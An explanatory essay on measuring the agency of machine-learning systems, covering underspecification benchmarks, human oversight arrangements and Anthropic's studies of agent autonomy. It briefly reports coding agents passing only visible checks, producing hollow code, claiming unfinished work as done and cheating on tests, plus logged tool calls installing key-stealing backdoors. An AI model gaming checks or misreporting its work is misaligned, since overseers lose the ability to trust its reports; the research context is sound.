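# Measuring the agency of machine-learning systems

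## What it means for a system to have more or less agency

Machine-learning systems differ in how much they do on their own. A spam filter labels a message and stops. A coding system can take a one-sentence description of a fault, search the files, edit them, run the tests and try again for hours before anyone looks at the result. A system's *agency* is the degree to which it pursues goals by choosing its own means and taking its own actions. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) divides agency into four properties, each a matter of degree: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. A system with considerable agency is an *agentic system*. A *tool* is a system in which a person chooses or triggers every consequential step.

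Chan and colleagues were concerned about the harms of agentic systems and asked other researchers to develop metrics of agency. They argued that researchers could use these metrics to study when agency causes bad outcomes and when it only accompanies them.

### Terms

A toy example from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence illustrates much of the vocabulary. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, a vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Its *environment* is everything outside it that it interacts with. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. One simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Other policies choose some actions at random.

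In machine learning, developers choose a *training objective*, a number that measures how well the system is doing, and an algorithm produces the policy by adjusting the system's internal settings to improve that number. A poorly chosen objective can reward the wrong behavior. Russell and Norvig point out that if the cleaner's score is the amount of dirt it collects in a shift, it can get the best score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. Giving the cleaner a point for every clean square at every moment avoids this. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to seek. It need not match the training objective, because an observer can attribute a utility function to a finished system without knowing how it was trained.

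A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes a *language-model agent* when software runs it in a loop and turns its outputs into actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the loop as the defining feature because it lets the system work in several steps and change strategy in response to what happened. The surrounding software, called the *scaffold* or harness, supplies tools, memory, instructions and permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the examples of memory, a computer interface and a web browser, along with the code that connects them to the model.

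Researchers don't observe agency directly, so they measure a *proxy*, such as the share of tasks that a system finishes without help. A *confound* is anything other than agency that changes the proxy. Scaffolds can introduce many confounds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model stayed fixed and the researchers added a short instruction encouraging the agent to stop and report difficulties. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, rose by between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points across four configurations. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and went in no consistent direction. Someone who compared two models on ARC-AGI-3 with that instruction in only one of the scaffolds could mistake its effect for a difference between the models.

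### The four properties

Chan and colleagues define the properties as follows:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal set by its operators or designers without a concrete specification of how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
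- Long-term planning is the degree to which design or training has led the system to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both.

Underspecification is defined by what the system can accomplish, although the word suggests a fault in the instructions. A chatbot that fails at a vague request does not have more agency because the request was vague. Goal-directedness is defined by how the system acts, regardless of what happens inside it, so an observer can apply the definition to a system whose training is a trade secret.

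The last part of the definition of long-term planning is broad enough to include pure prediction. A climate model that projects temperatures for the year 2100 would satisfy it without making any decisions. Chan and colleagues partly allow for such cases, because they claim only that the properties tend to increase agency, "particularly in combination". A system with a high value on one property and values near zero on the others may have little agency.

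### Degrees instead of a dividing line

Chan and colleagues decline to say which systems are agents because they expect a yes-or-no definition to meet disagreement among philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists, who all use the concept differently. People can more easily agree that one system has more of some property than another.

Russell and Norvig reach a similar conclusion from engineering. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting upon it. A pocket calculator qualifies because it can be viewed as perceiving "2 + 2 =" and acting by displaying "4". They add that this analysis would hardly help anyone understand a calculator, and that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who use a different and longer list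 of dimensions, also treat agency as graded, ranking a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat.

Some papers separate agents from other systems with a yes-or-no test. For the purposes of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a system without an agentic loop is not an AI agent. This test is convenient for deciding which systems a set of safety controls should cover. But it doesn't distinguish an agent that must wait for approval before each action from one that runs unattended for a day, since both have a loop. To tell them apart, the paper uses the agent's degree of "autonomy", which approval checkpoints can restrict.

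Although agency is a matter of degree, people can still set limits on it. Chan and colleagues suggest that it might be good to agree collectively on a threshold of agency above which nobody could use a system in certain sectors, such as energy, finance, health care or the military. Choosing the threshold would be a political decision, but determining whether a given system exceeds it would require measurement.

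### A literature review, done two ways

Chan and colleagues illustrate differences in agency with the task of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the person types in queries, clicks on results, reads papers, looks through bibliographies, copies what is relevant into a document and edits the text. The search engine only returns a list of results for each query. A more agentic system would take just the topic and go through the related work on the internet without further input. Chan and colleagues cite WebGPT, a language model that can browse the web, as able to do this "to some extent".

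Underspecification, one of the four definitions, clearly rises, because the person now names an outcome and the system decides which queries to run and which papers matter. Long-term planning also rises. To judge whether a bibliography is worth following, the system has to keep track of what turned up several steps earlier, which the person did when using a search engine.

Directness of impact rises less, because although nobody intervenes between queries, the system produces a document that a person will normally read before anything else happens. Goal-directedness is the hardest to judge. Engineers also tune search engines to objectives, and "return the most relevant pages" may predict a search engine's behaviour well. The reviewing system has a broader objective, but it does not necessarily fit that objective more closely. The judgement that it is "more agentic" therefore rests mainly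 on underspecification and planning.

A small change to the example would raise the system's directness alone. Suppose the reviewing system could buy access to papers behind a paywall. It would then spend its user's money without anyone approving each purchase, but its method of finding papers would stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a commercial agent, Manus AI, as able to automate online purchases.

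Chan and colleagues also note that the user of the more agentic system would not need "or be able to" specify which papers were relevant. The same change that saves the user effort therefore also reduces their control.

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, although in ordinary speech one might just call the reviewing system more autonomous. They quote the roboticist George Bekey, who defines autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period. In the four-property scheme, autonomy is closest to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other properties. Many factory robots meet Bekey's definition, but they operate strictly within the factory, and their actions affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues say that such robots "do not have agency", but "very little agency" would fit their account better, since they have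 just given up the yes-or-no definition.

### Where the properties come from

Much of the list has a counterpart in economics. Principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform some service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. Its main case is a company's owners and their manager. If both sides look after their own interests, the manager will not always do what is best for the owners. The owners can pay for monitoring and the manager can spend resources on guarantees of good conduct, but some loss generally remains.

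Chan and colleagues treat humans as principals and algorithmic systems as agents, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Three of the properties then have counterparts in principal-agent theory. The agent acts on the principal's behalf (directness of impact), the principal's goals may lie far in the future (long-term planning), and the principal does not tell the agent how to do the work (underspecification).

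This origin explains why people would want underspecification. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that successful delegation requires discretion as well as shared goals. A manager who has to ask about every invoice saves the owner very little work. But discretion comes with differences in what each side knows, which can cause problems by themselves. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a principal in the idealised economic model who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent act as she wishes, even when their goals differ. Conversely, an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still act against her wishes because the two have different information. This complicates measurement because a bad result from a delegated task does not show, without further evidence, that the system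 was pursuing some other goal.

In economics, an agent acts on someone's behalf, whereas in AI textbooks it only has to act towards a goal. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for every possible history of observations, selects the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given that history and its built-in knowledge. Chan and colleagues find both goal-directedness and underspecification in this definition. Its performance measure corresponds to what they call a "quantifiable objective".

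Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett for one of the most popular accounts of when to attribute agency. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), an early statement of that account, distinguishes three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's electrical state, which would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one follows the program, assuming that nothing breaks down. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the *intentional stance*, in which one ascribes to the machine the goals of chess and information about the position, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it.

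For Dennett, doubts about whether the computer *really* has desires are misplaced. The ascription earns its keep by predicting behaviour, and the calculation comes out the same whether one speaks of desires or of goal specifications. The choice of stance is also pragmatic. The machine's opponent may take the intentional stance while its repairman takes the physical one, and neither is mistaken. (Some critics go further and deny that agency is a property of the system at all.)

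The intentional stance is hard to use for measurement because its predictions depend on what information a system has as well as on its goals. Dennett observes that when such a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our guesses about what the person knew or how much they cared, and only later doubt their rationality. An observer who can keep making such revisions can defend almost any hypothesis about a system's goal.

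The other difficulty is that behaviour can fit a goal perfectly until conditions change. Russell and Norvig describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, and then pulls the caterpillar in as food for her young. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step and continues the plan unchanged, even after dozens of interventions. Assuming that she is trying to provision her eggs predicts her behaviour very well when she is undisturbed, so a test based only on undisturbed wasps would overrate their goal-directedness.

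### What the account leaves out

None of the four definitions depends on consciousness. Chan and colleagues explicitly set aside experience and emotion, and Dennett's chess example shows why they can. Predicting the machine's moves from its goals works equally well whether or not the machine is conscious.

They also set aside rationality, because a system may pursue an objective clumsily and still be goal-directed to some degree. The exclusion is incomplete, however, because underspecification is defined by what a system *can accomplish*, which depends on competence. A more capable system will tend to score higher on underspecification for that reason alone.

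Leaving out moral responsibility is more contested. Some critics describe AI agency as a myth that hides the people who build these systems and the often exploited workers whose labour goes into them. Chan and colleagues share this worry, but they chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who think machines cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own. They hold that humans remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

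That settles how the paper uses the word, but how the public will understand it is an empirical question. The paper cites a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba about fictional AI robots, in which respondents tended to place moral responsibility on the developers rather than the robots. This supports the paper's position, though a single survey about fictional robots is weak evidence.

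## Underspecified goals and what the system must work out for itself

### Two meanings of the word

Machine-learning researchers already used the word "underspecification" for a weakness in how developers train and test models before Chan and colleagues used it to name one of their four properties. Chan and colleagues cite a paper on that weakness, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), next to their own definition. The two meanings are related and easy to confuse.

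D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out test data of the same kind as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. The copies classified 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A developer could not tell from the ordinary test which copies would do better on pixelated images, so one who trained a single copy would get a better or worse one by luck.

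A simple epidemic model shows the same thing. Early infection counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, parameter pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

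For Chan and colleagues, underspecification is a property of a finished system and describes what it can accomplish without being told how. D'Amour and colleagues give a general definition that covers both this meaning and the one used in training. They call the solution to a problem underspecified if many distinct solutions solve the problem equally well. In training, the solutions are models that the test score can't distinguish, and which one results is a matter of chance. This is a defect because models that looked equivalent turn out to differ. When a person gives an agent a goal, the solutions are courses of action and the agent chooses one, which is often the reason for delegating.

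The training problem can still affect agents. Two coding agents trained identically except for the random seed could finish the same test tasks equally often but make different choices when an instruction is vague.

### How much an instruction leaves open

An instruction rules out some courses of action, and the system chooses among the rest. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the reward also guides the system without fully specifying what it should do. For example, designers can reward a Go program for winning without specifying its moves. Chan and colleagues argue that a more agentic system therefore has a larger space of solutions to search, and may find better ones than a person would. Their example is AlphaGo, which played an apparently confusing move, move 37, in the match it won against the champion Lee Sedol.

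A made-up example can put numbers on this. It is an illustration and not a published measure. Suppose a task consists of 10 choices with 4 options each. There are then 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ possible sequences, a little over a million, and singling out one of them takes 20 bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. Suppose also that 1,024 of the sequences, or 2¹⁰, reach the goal. If a person states only the goal, the system has to supply

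log₂(2²⁰ / 2¹⁰) = 10 bits.

If the person also gives a recipe that fixes 8 of the choices, only 16 endings remain. Four of them succeed, so the system has to supply log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. A system that chose at random would succeed once in 1,024 attempts with the goal alone and once in 4 with the recipe. A 25% success rate would therefore be remarkable with the goal alone but no better than chance with the recipe.

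The recipe contains 16 bits of detail but reduces what the system must work out by only 8 bits. The other 8 bits rule out 1,020 of the 1,024 sequences that would have worked. A recipe can therefore make a task easier while excluding most of the good solutions, and a bad recipe could exclude all of them.

Nobody can list every possible sequence for a real software repair, and the number of bits would depend on how one divided the work into choices. The calculation also describes the task, so it is informative about a system only if the system succeeds. But it does suggest an experiment in which researchers keep the task fixed, remove information from the instruction and measure how far the success rate falls.

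### What SWE-bench Verified screened out

Many of these experiments use software repairs, because automated tests can check the result. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, a system receives a real report of a problem from one of 12 Python projects and edits the project's code. Tests the system has not seen then check the edits. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems. According to *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the subset left out problems with invalid tests and problems that human annotators judged underspecified, meaning that the report lacked information an expert would need to solve the problem.

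This screening made the scores a fairer measure of repair skill, since a system should not lose marks for failing to guess what no expert could know. It also removed most of the evidence about how systems handle vague requests. The remaining reports still describe a fault and leave the edits to the system, so a high score is evidence of underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense. But it covers only cases where the person's goal is clear and the method is open, while in ordinary use both can be unclear.

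### Withholding part of the request

Vijayvargiya and colleagues made the 500 reports vague again by having a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite each one as a short summary without important details such as error messages and code. They then compared three settings: the agent received the full report, only the summary, or the summary plus the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

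All six models did significantly better when they could ask questions than with the summary alone, by as much as 74% in relative terms. They did better still with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance by asking, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The full-report setting also included developers' discussion of the problem, so the comparison is not exact. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 on only 100 of the summaries to save money.

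A summary can omit a detail without omitting anything the agent needs. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the effect of each omission. They took long tasks from three existing benchmarks, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions and ran agents several times on each altered task. They called an omission *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded but the end states differed, and *benign* if the agent reliably reached the same successful end state. As with D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers, differences between the attempts show what the specification left undecided.

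On tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 100% of tasks with full instructions, 60.5% with one piece missing and 38.7% with two. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The drop is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose tasks that the model could already do and chose omissions so that half were outcome-critical. It is more informative that, before they selected the omissions this way, only 15 of 233 shortened instructions for tasks in a simulated software company turned out to be benign. Even this sample favoured information that looked important and hard to guess, so it does not show how often omissions matter in everyday use.

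A more basic problem with using these results to measure agency is that, if the missing detail exists only in the user's head, failing to find it shows nothing about an agent's ability to work things out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks designed to avoid this. Each of its 64 software and research tasks has five requirements, all of which an agent can discover from the project's code, its records or experiments. The *full* instruction states all five. The *partial* instruction states what a user with an incomplete understanding would ask for, at most two of the five. In the *literal* condition, the agent receives the partial instruction and is told to treat it as complete.

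The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a model's first submission met all five requirements.

| Model | Full | Partial | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The eight strongest models' scores fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points when they were given the partial instruction instead of the full one. This is better evidence about underspecification than the other two experiments, because the agents could have found what they needed. However, the all-or-nothing scoring makes the loss look larger. GPT-5.6-Sol still met 48.8% of the individual requirements with the partial instruction, compared with 88.8% with the full one.

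Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts with the partial instruction. In 21 of them, the agent never fixed the violation, even though a test it had run printed it. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. The agents did worse on research tasks than on software tasks, probably because a program that breaks a requirement often fails visibly when someone runs it, while an experiment with a badly chosen control runs without an error.

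The bottom row of the table shows why the drop alone isn't a sufficient measure: Qwen3.8-27B's score didn't fall because it started at zero. A measurement of underspecification has to report how often the system succeeds as well as how little it was told, and ideally why it failed. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) attempts to explain failures on 163 software tasks by sorting the gaps in each attempt into requirements, planning and implementation. This matters because a system that understood the request but wrote faulty code has a different weakness from one that never understood it. The sorting relies partly on a language model's judgement.

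### Guesswork and spoilers

Benchmark designers who try to avoid vague tasks can specify them too fully. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, adds requirements to each task to make the specification unambiguous. *SpecBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this type do not measure the ability to design requirements, although coding agents now offer planning modes for that purpose. The added requirements also did not remove all ambiguity. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) recounts that OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after finding underspecified prompts and overly restrictive tests in Pro as well.

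Some of the missing information has nothing to do with agency. A hidden test may call a new function by a name that appears in neither the task description nor the existing code, so an agent that writes the right function under a different name fails. Giving the agent the name removes this guesswork, but describing what goes inside the function gives away part of the solution. In one task for a program called Ansible, a minimal hint gives the name, file location and inputs of a function that picks a language setting. The complete hint also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, and is thirteen times as long.

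*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* compares such hints on 68 tasks from Pro. Minimal hints raised the success rate of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 10.3% to 29.4%, and that of GPT 5.6 Luna from 55.9% to 73.5%. When the researchers added descriptions of how the code should behave, DeepSeek's rate rose to 72.1% in one comparison but was only 27.9% in another, which used the same kinds of description in a different layout. Each configuration also had only one attempt per task. The results support the claim that agents need the names, but they don't establish how much agents gain from being told the method.

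### Remembering a method

A system can also succeed without instructions because it has seen the solution before. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe how Qwen 3 Coder correctly fixed the handling of two-digit years with only a summary of the problem. The model recalled internet standards and common programming conventions, assumed that the cutoff at the year 70 was wrong, and changed it without exploring much of the code. The researchers suggest this might reflect broad knowledge of software engineering, but they also list leaked test data as a possible reason for high scores on the summaries.

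The operator specified no method in either case, so the success counts under the wording of Chan and colleagues' definition. But if the training data contained this repair, someone had already specified the method. In the example of the 10 choices, a model that had memorised one winning sequence would supply all 10 bits but might fail if the task changed slightly. Expert knowledge is harder to classify because human engineers also rely on remembered conventions. New tasks help distinguish recalling a method from working one out, especially if the solution depends on records specific to one project.

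### Meeting the goal on paper

In the experiments so far, "success" has meant doing what the person wanted. A system can also follow an instruction exactly and fail to do what the person wanted, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again. Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that builds the module as requested will charge customers twice.

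Whether that agent shows a high degree of underspecification depends on what counts as its goal. It produced a working retry module without being told how, but if the goal was to complete each order with one charge, it failed. An evaluator has to define the goal before the test, as Liu and colleagues do by fixing the requirements and hiding the checks from the agent.

A system can also pass the checks it can see without doing the task properly. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents to order. Recurring failures included agents that worked only on the cases their builders could see, code that looked complete but did little when it ran, and unsupported claims that the work was finished. A test with weak checks would count some of these failures as successes and overrate the system. Cheating also distorts tests of how long a task a system can finish.

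This doesn't mean an agent should always look past the literal request, because a request constrains an agent less the more freely the agent interprets it. Liu and colleagues treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs, which works in their tasks because each one has a fixed set of true requirements. A real shop owner might have wanted only the module and object to an agent that also changed how the shop records payments.

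### When the system asks

When an agent is unsure what a person wants, asking can be good judgement or a way of handing the work back, depending largely on where the answer is. If a user says "Book a reasonable flight", one of Pu and colleagues' examples, only the user knows the budget, and an agent that guesses it correctly has been lucky. The answer to the payment problem was in the logs, so an agent that asked about it would have handed the user a question it could have answered itself.

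Liu and colleagues studied 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Users afterwards added useful requirements, 52% of which the agent could have inferred from the project.

Pu and colleagues propose that an agent should ask a question when the expected value of the answer outweighs the interruption, delay and lost trust that asking causes. They do not yet combine these into a single score, but they report success rates with and without questions. On MCP-Atlas, the ability to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 13.2 points when one piece of information was missing and by 41.9 points when two were missing.

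Current models differ in how well they judge when to ask for missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full report or a summary and recorded whether they asked any questions in the first three turns. With a neutral prompt that allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases where it had only a summary. A prompt stressing that success depended on having all the details reduced this to 18%, and the model asked unnecessarily in only 3% of the cases with a full report. Under the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked more than 90% of the time whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

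A count of clarification questions, such as Anthropic's, is therefore ambiguous as a sign of agency. Few questions can mean that a system found the answers itself or that it didn't notice they were missing. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first, then ask only about what they couldn't find there. When an agent asks, the answers are part of the specification. If a user's replies supplied 3 of the 10 bits in the earlier example, the system would have supplied 7, but a test that reported only the final success would count all 10 as the system's.

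## Direct impact on the world and how it is measured

Directness of impact, the second of Chan and colleagues' four properties, concerns how directly a system's output affects the world. For example, an agent can work out a repair by itself but change nothing until someone accepts it. Researchers have estimated directness from records of agents at work and from the agents' code. Two mathematical measures of influence that predate language-model agents are also relevant.

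### From output to effect

Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. In the most cautious arrangement, the model drafts advice, and an employee reads it, decides and makes the payment. The shop could instead let the model prepare each payment for an employee to approve. It could let the model announce a payment that goes through after ten minutes unless an employee stops it. Or it could let the model make payments with nobody watching.

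These arrangements have names, which Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, take from a taxonomy by Simmler and Frischknecht. With a human *in the loop*, a person approves the action. With a human *on the loop*, the action goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. With a human *off the loop*, the system acts and then informs the person, and with a human *out of the loop*, it acts independently. The model that only drafts advice comes before all of these, because the employee makes the decision. (Other scales, such as the one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, are built around the user's role.)

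It makes more sense to treat a payment that an employee can stop during a ten-minute delay as an intermediate case of directness. Chan and colleagues describe directness as acting "without a human in the loop", which would put this payment in the same class as one nobody watches, but their definition also mentions intervention, and the employee can intervene. How far the employee reduces directness depends on whether they have the time and information to act, so the delay offers little protection at night if nobody is at work.

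A single system can also fall under several of these descriptions. If the shop requires approval only for refunds above $20, the model's impact is direct only for smaller refunds. Directness therefore depends on the kind of action and the setup, so one label for a whole system can be misleading.

### Size, reversibility and influence through people

Directness doesn't depend on how much an action matters or whether anyone can undo it. Refunds of $5 and $50,000 are equally direct if nobody checks either. The same is true of issuing a store credit, which a shop can cancel, and sending an email, which it can't take back.

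An effect can be very large without being direct. A chatbot that persuades thousands of people to put their savings into a bad investment moves no money itself, because each person decides whether to make the transfer. Its influence is *mediated*, and its directness with respect to the money is close to zero however much people lose.

The distinction is harder to draw when a system's output reaches people without a check. Chan and colleagues cite work by Krueger and others on prediction algorithms that, depending on how developers train them, can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. A video recommender, for example, might make its users' tastes more predictable. Nobody approves each recommendation, so the recommender directly changes what appears on the screen, but its effect on what the user later enjoys or buys is mediated. Directness of impact doesn't capture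 this influence on users' interests, but Chan and colleagues say it increases a system's agency. An evaluator has to specify which effect they are measuring before judging how direct it is.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of records to study how people use agents. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which connects customers' software to its Claude models. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, for example to edit a file or send an email. Anthropic could examine these calls only individually. The second is records of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company could follow from start to finish.

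Claude scored the API calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it operated independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group. It regards the scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements, because it set no fixed criteria for each level.

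| Group of tool calls | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Installing disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Running automated checks of system health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The autonomy score is a poor measure of directness because it combines directness with something closer to underspecification. An automated health check can run without human involvement and change almost nothing. The agents that moved chemicals scored low, perhaps because they had explicit instructions, but explicit instructions don't mean that a person intervened between the command and the movement of the containers.

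Separate classifications in the same study are more relevant. Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be in the loop "in some way" for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending a customer an email.

Claude also made these judgements, and it often overestimated human involvement. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a person's words because the agent is moderating that person's messages. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, but they are upper bounds only on the involvement that appears in the transcript.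 A customer's staff may review everything the agent produces before it takes effect, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

Some of the actions may also have had no real-world effect. The same tool call can place a real trade or a simulated one, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades Claude ordered were real. It also believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

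The 0.8% figure amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and it depends on counting calls instead of tasks. If an agent edits files 199 times and then emails a customer in every run, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but every run includes an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row.

Human involvement also varies with task complexity, which an overall average doesn't show. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of the calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

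### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic used the Claude Code records to measure how long an agent works between contacts with a person. Each *turn* begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then declined somewhat.

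Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn without more human involvement. Time horizons avoid this problem because they measure how long the task would take a person. Turn length rose smoothly across releases of new models, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain the increase. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks.

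By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

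This is plausible, but the interruptions could have other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. An interruption rate of 9% of turns also doesn't show how closely users watched the other 91%, because a user who watched and saw nothing wrong would leave the same record as one who wasn't watching.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), according to Claude's classification. In 7% of cases they had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Many of these interruptions are ordinary collaboration and would not have prevented a harmful action.

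Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), request missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). The last two reasons are most clearly relevant to directness, because Claude could not act, or chose not to act, until a person responded.

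Even an explicit approval is weak evidence if the person didn't read what they were approving, and a log doesn't show whether they did. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Robinette and others in which people in emergencies followed robots into further danger, apparently because they trusted the robots' designers. An evaluator could test a reviewer's attention by mixing deliberately bad actions into the real requests, in a setting where none of them could take effect, and counting how many of the bad actions the reviewer rejected.

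*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about 10 actions by Claude, and sometimes to more than 100. A user can therefore choose the goal without taking part in the individual steps. But Anthropic could not observe what happened after a session, including whether anyone used the code, and even a large number of unsupervised edits has little effect on the world if the user discards them.

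### Reading an agent's code

Someone with access to an agent's code can look for limits on its actions without running it, which costs less than testing and avoids the risk of damage during a test. Cihon and colleagues tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes. Two, the available actions and the environment, concern impact. The other three concern oversight: how the agents in a system call on one another, whether they consult a human, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

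The raters looked for particular settings in the code, such as the single line that determines whether an AutoGen agent consults its user after every step, only about when to stop, or never. The table shows how many of the ten applications received each rating. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

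| Attribute | What the highest rating means | Low | Middle | High | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run arbitrary code | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the local machine | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | No limit on interactions between agents | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Never consults the user | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
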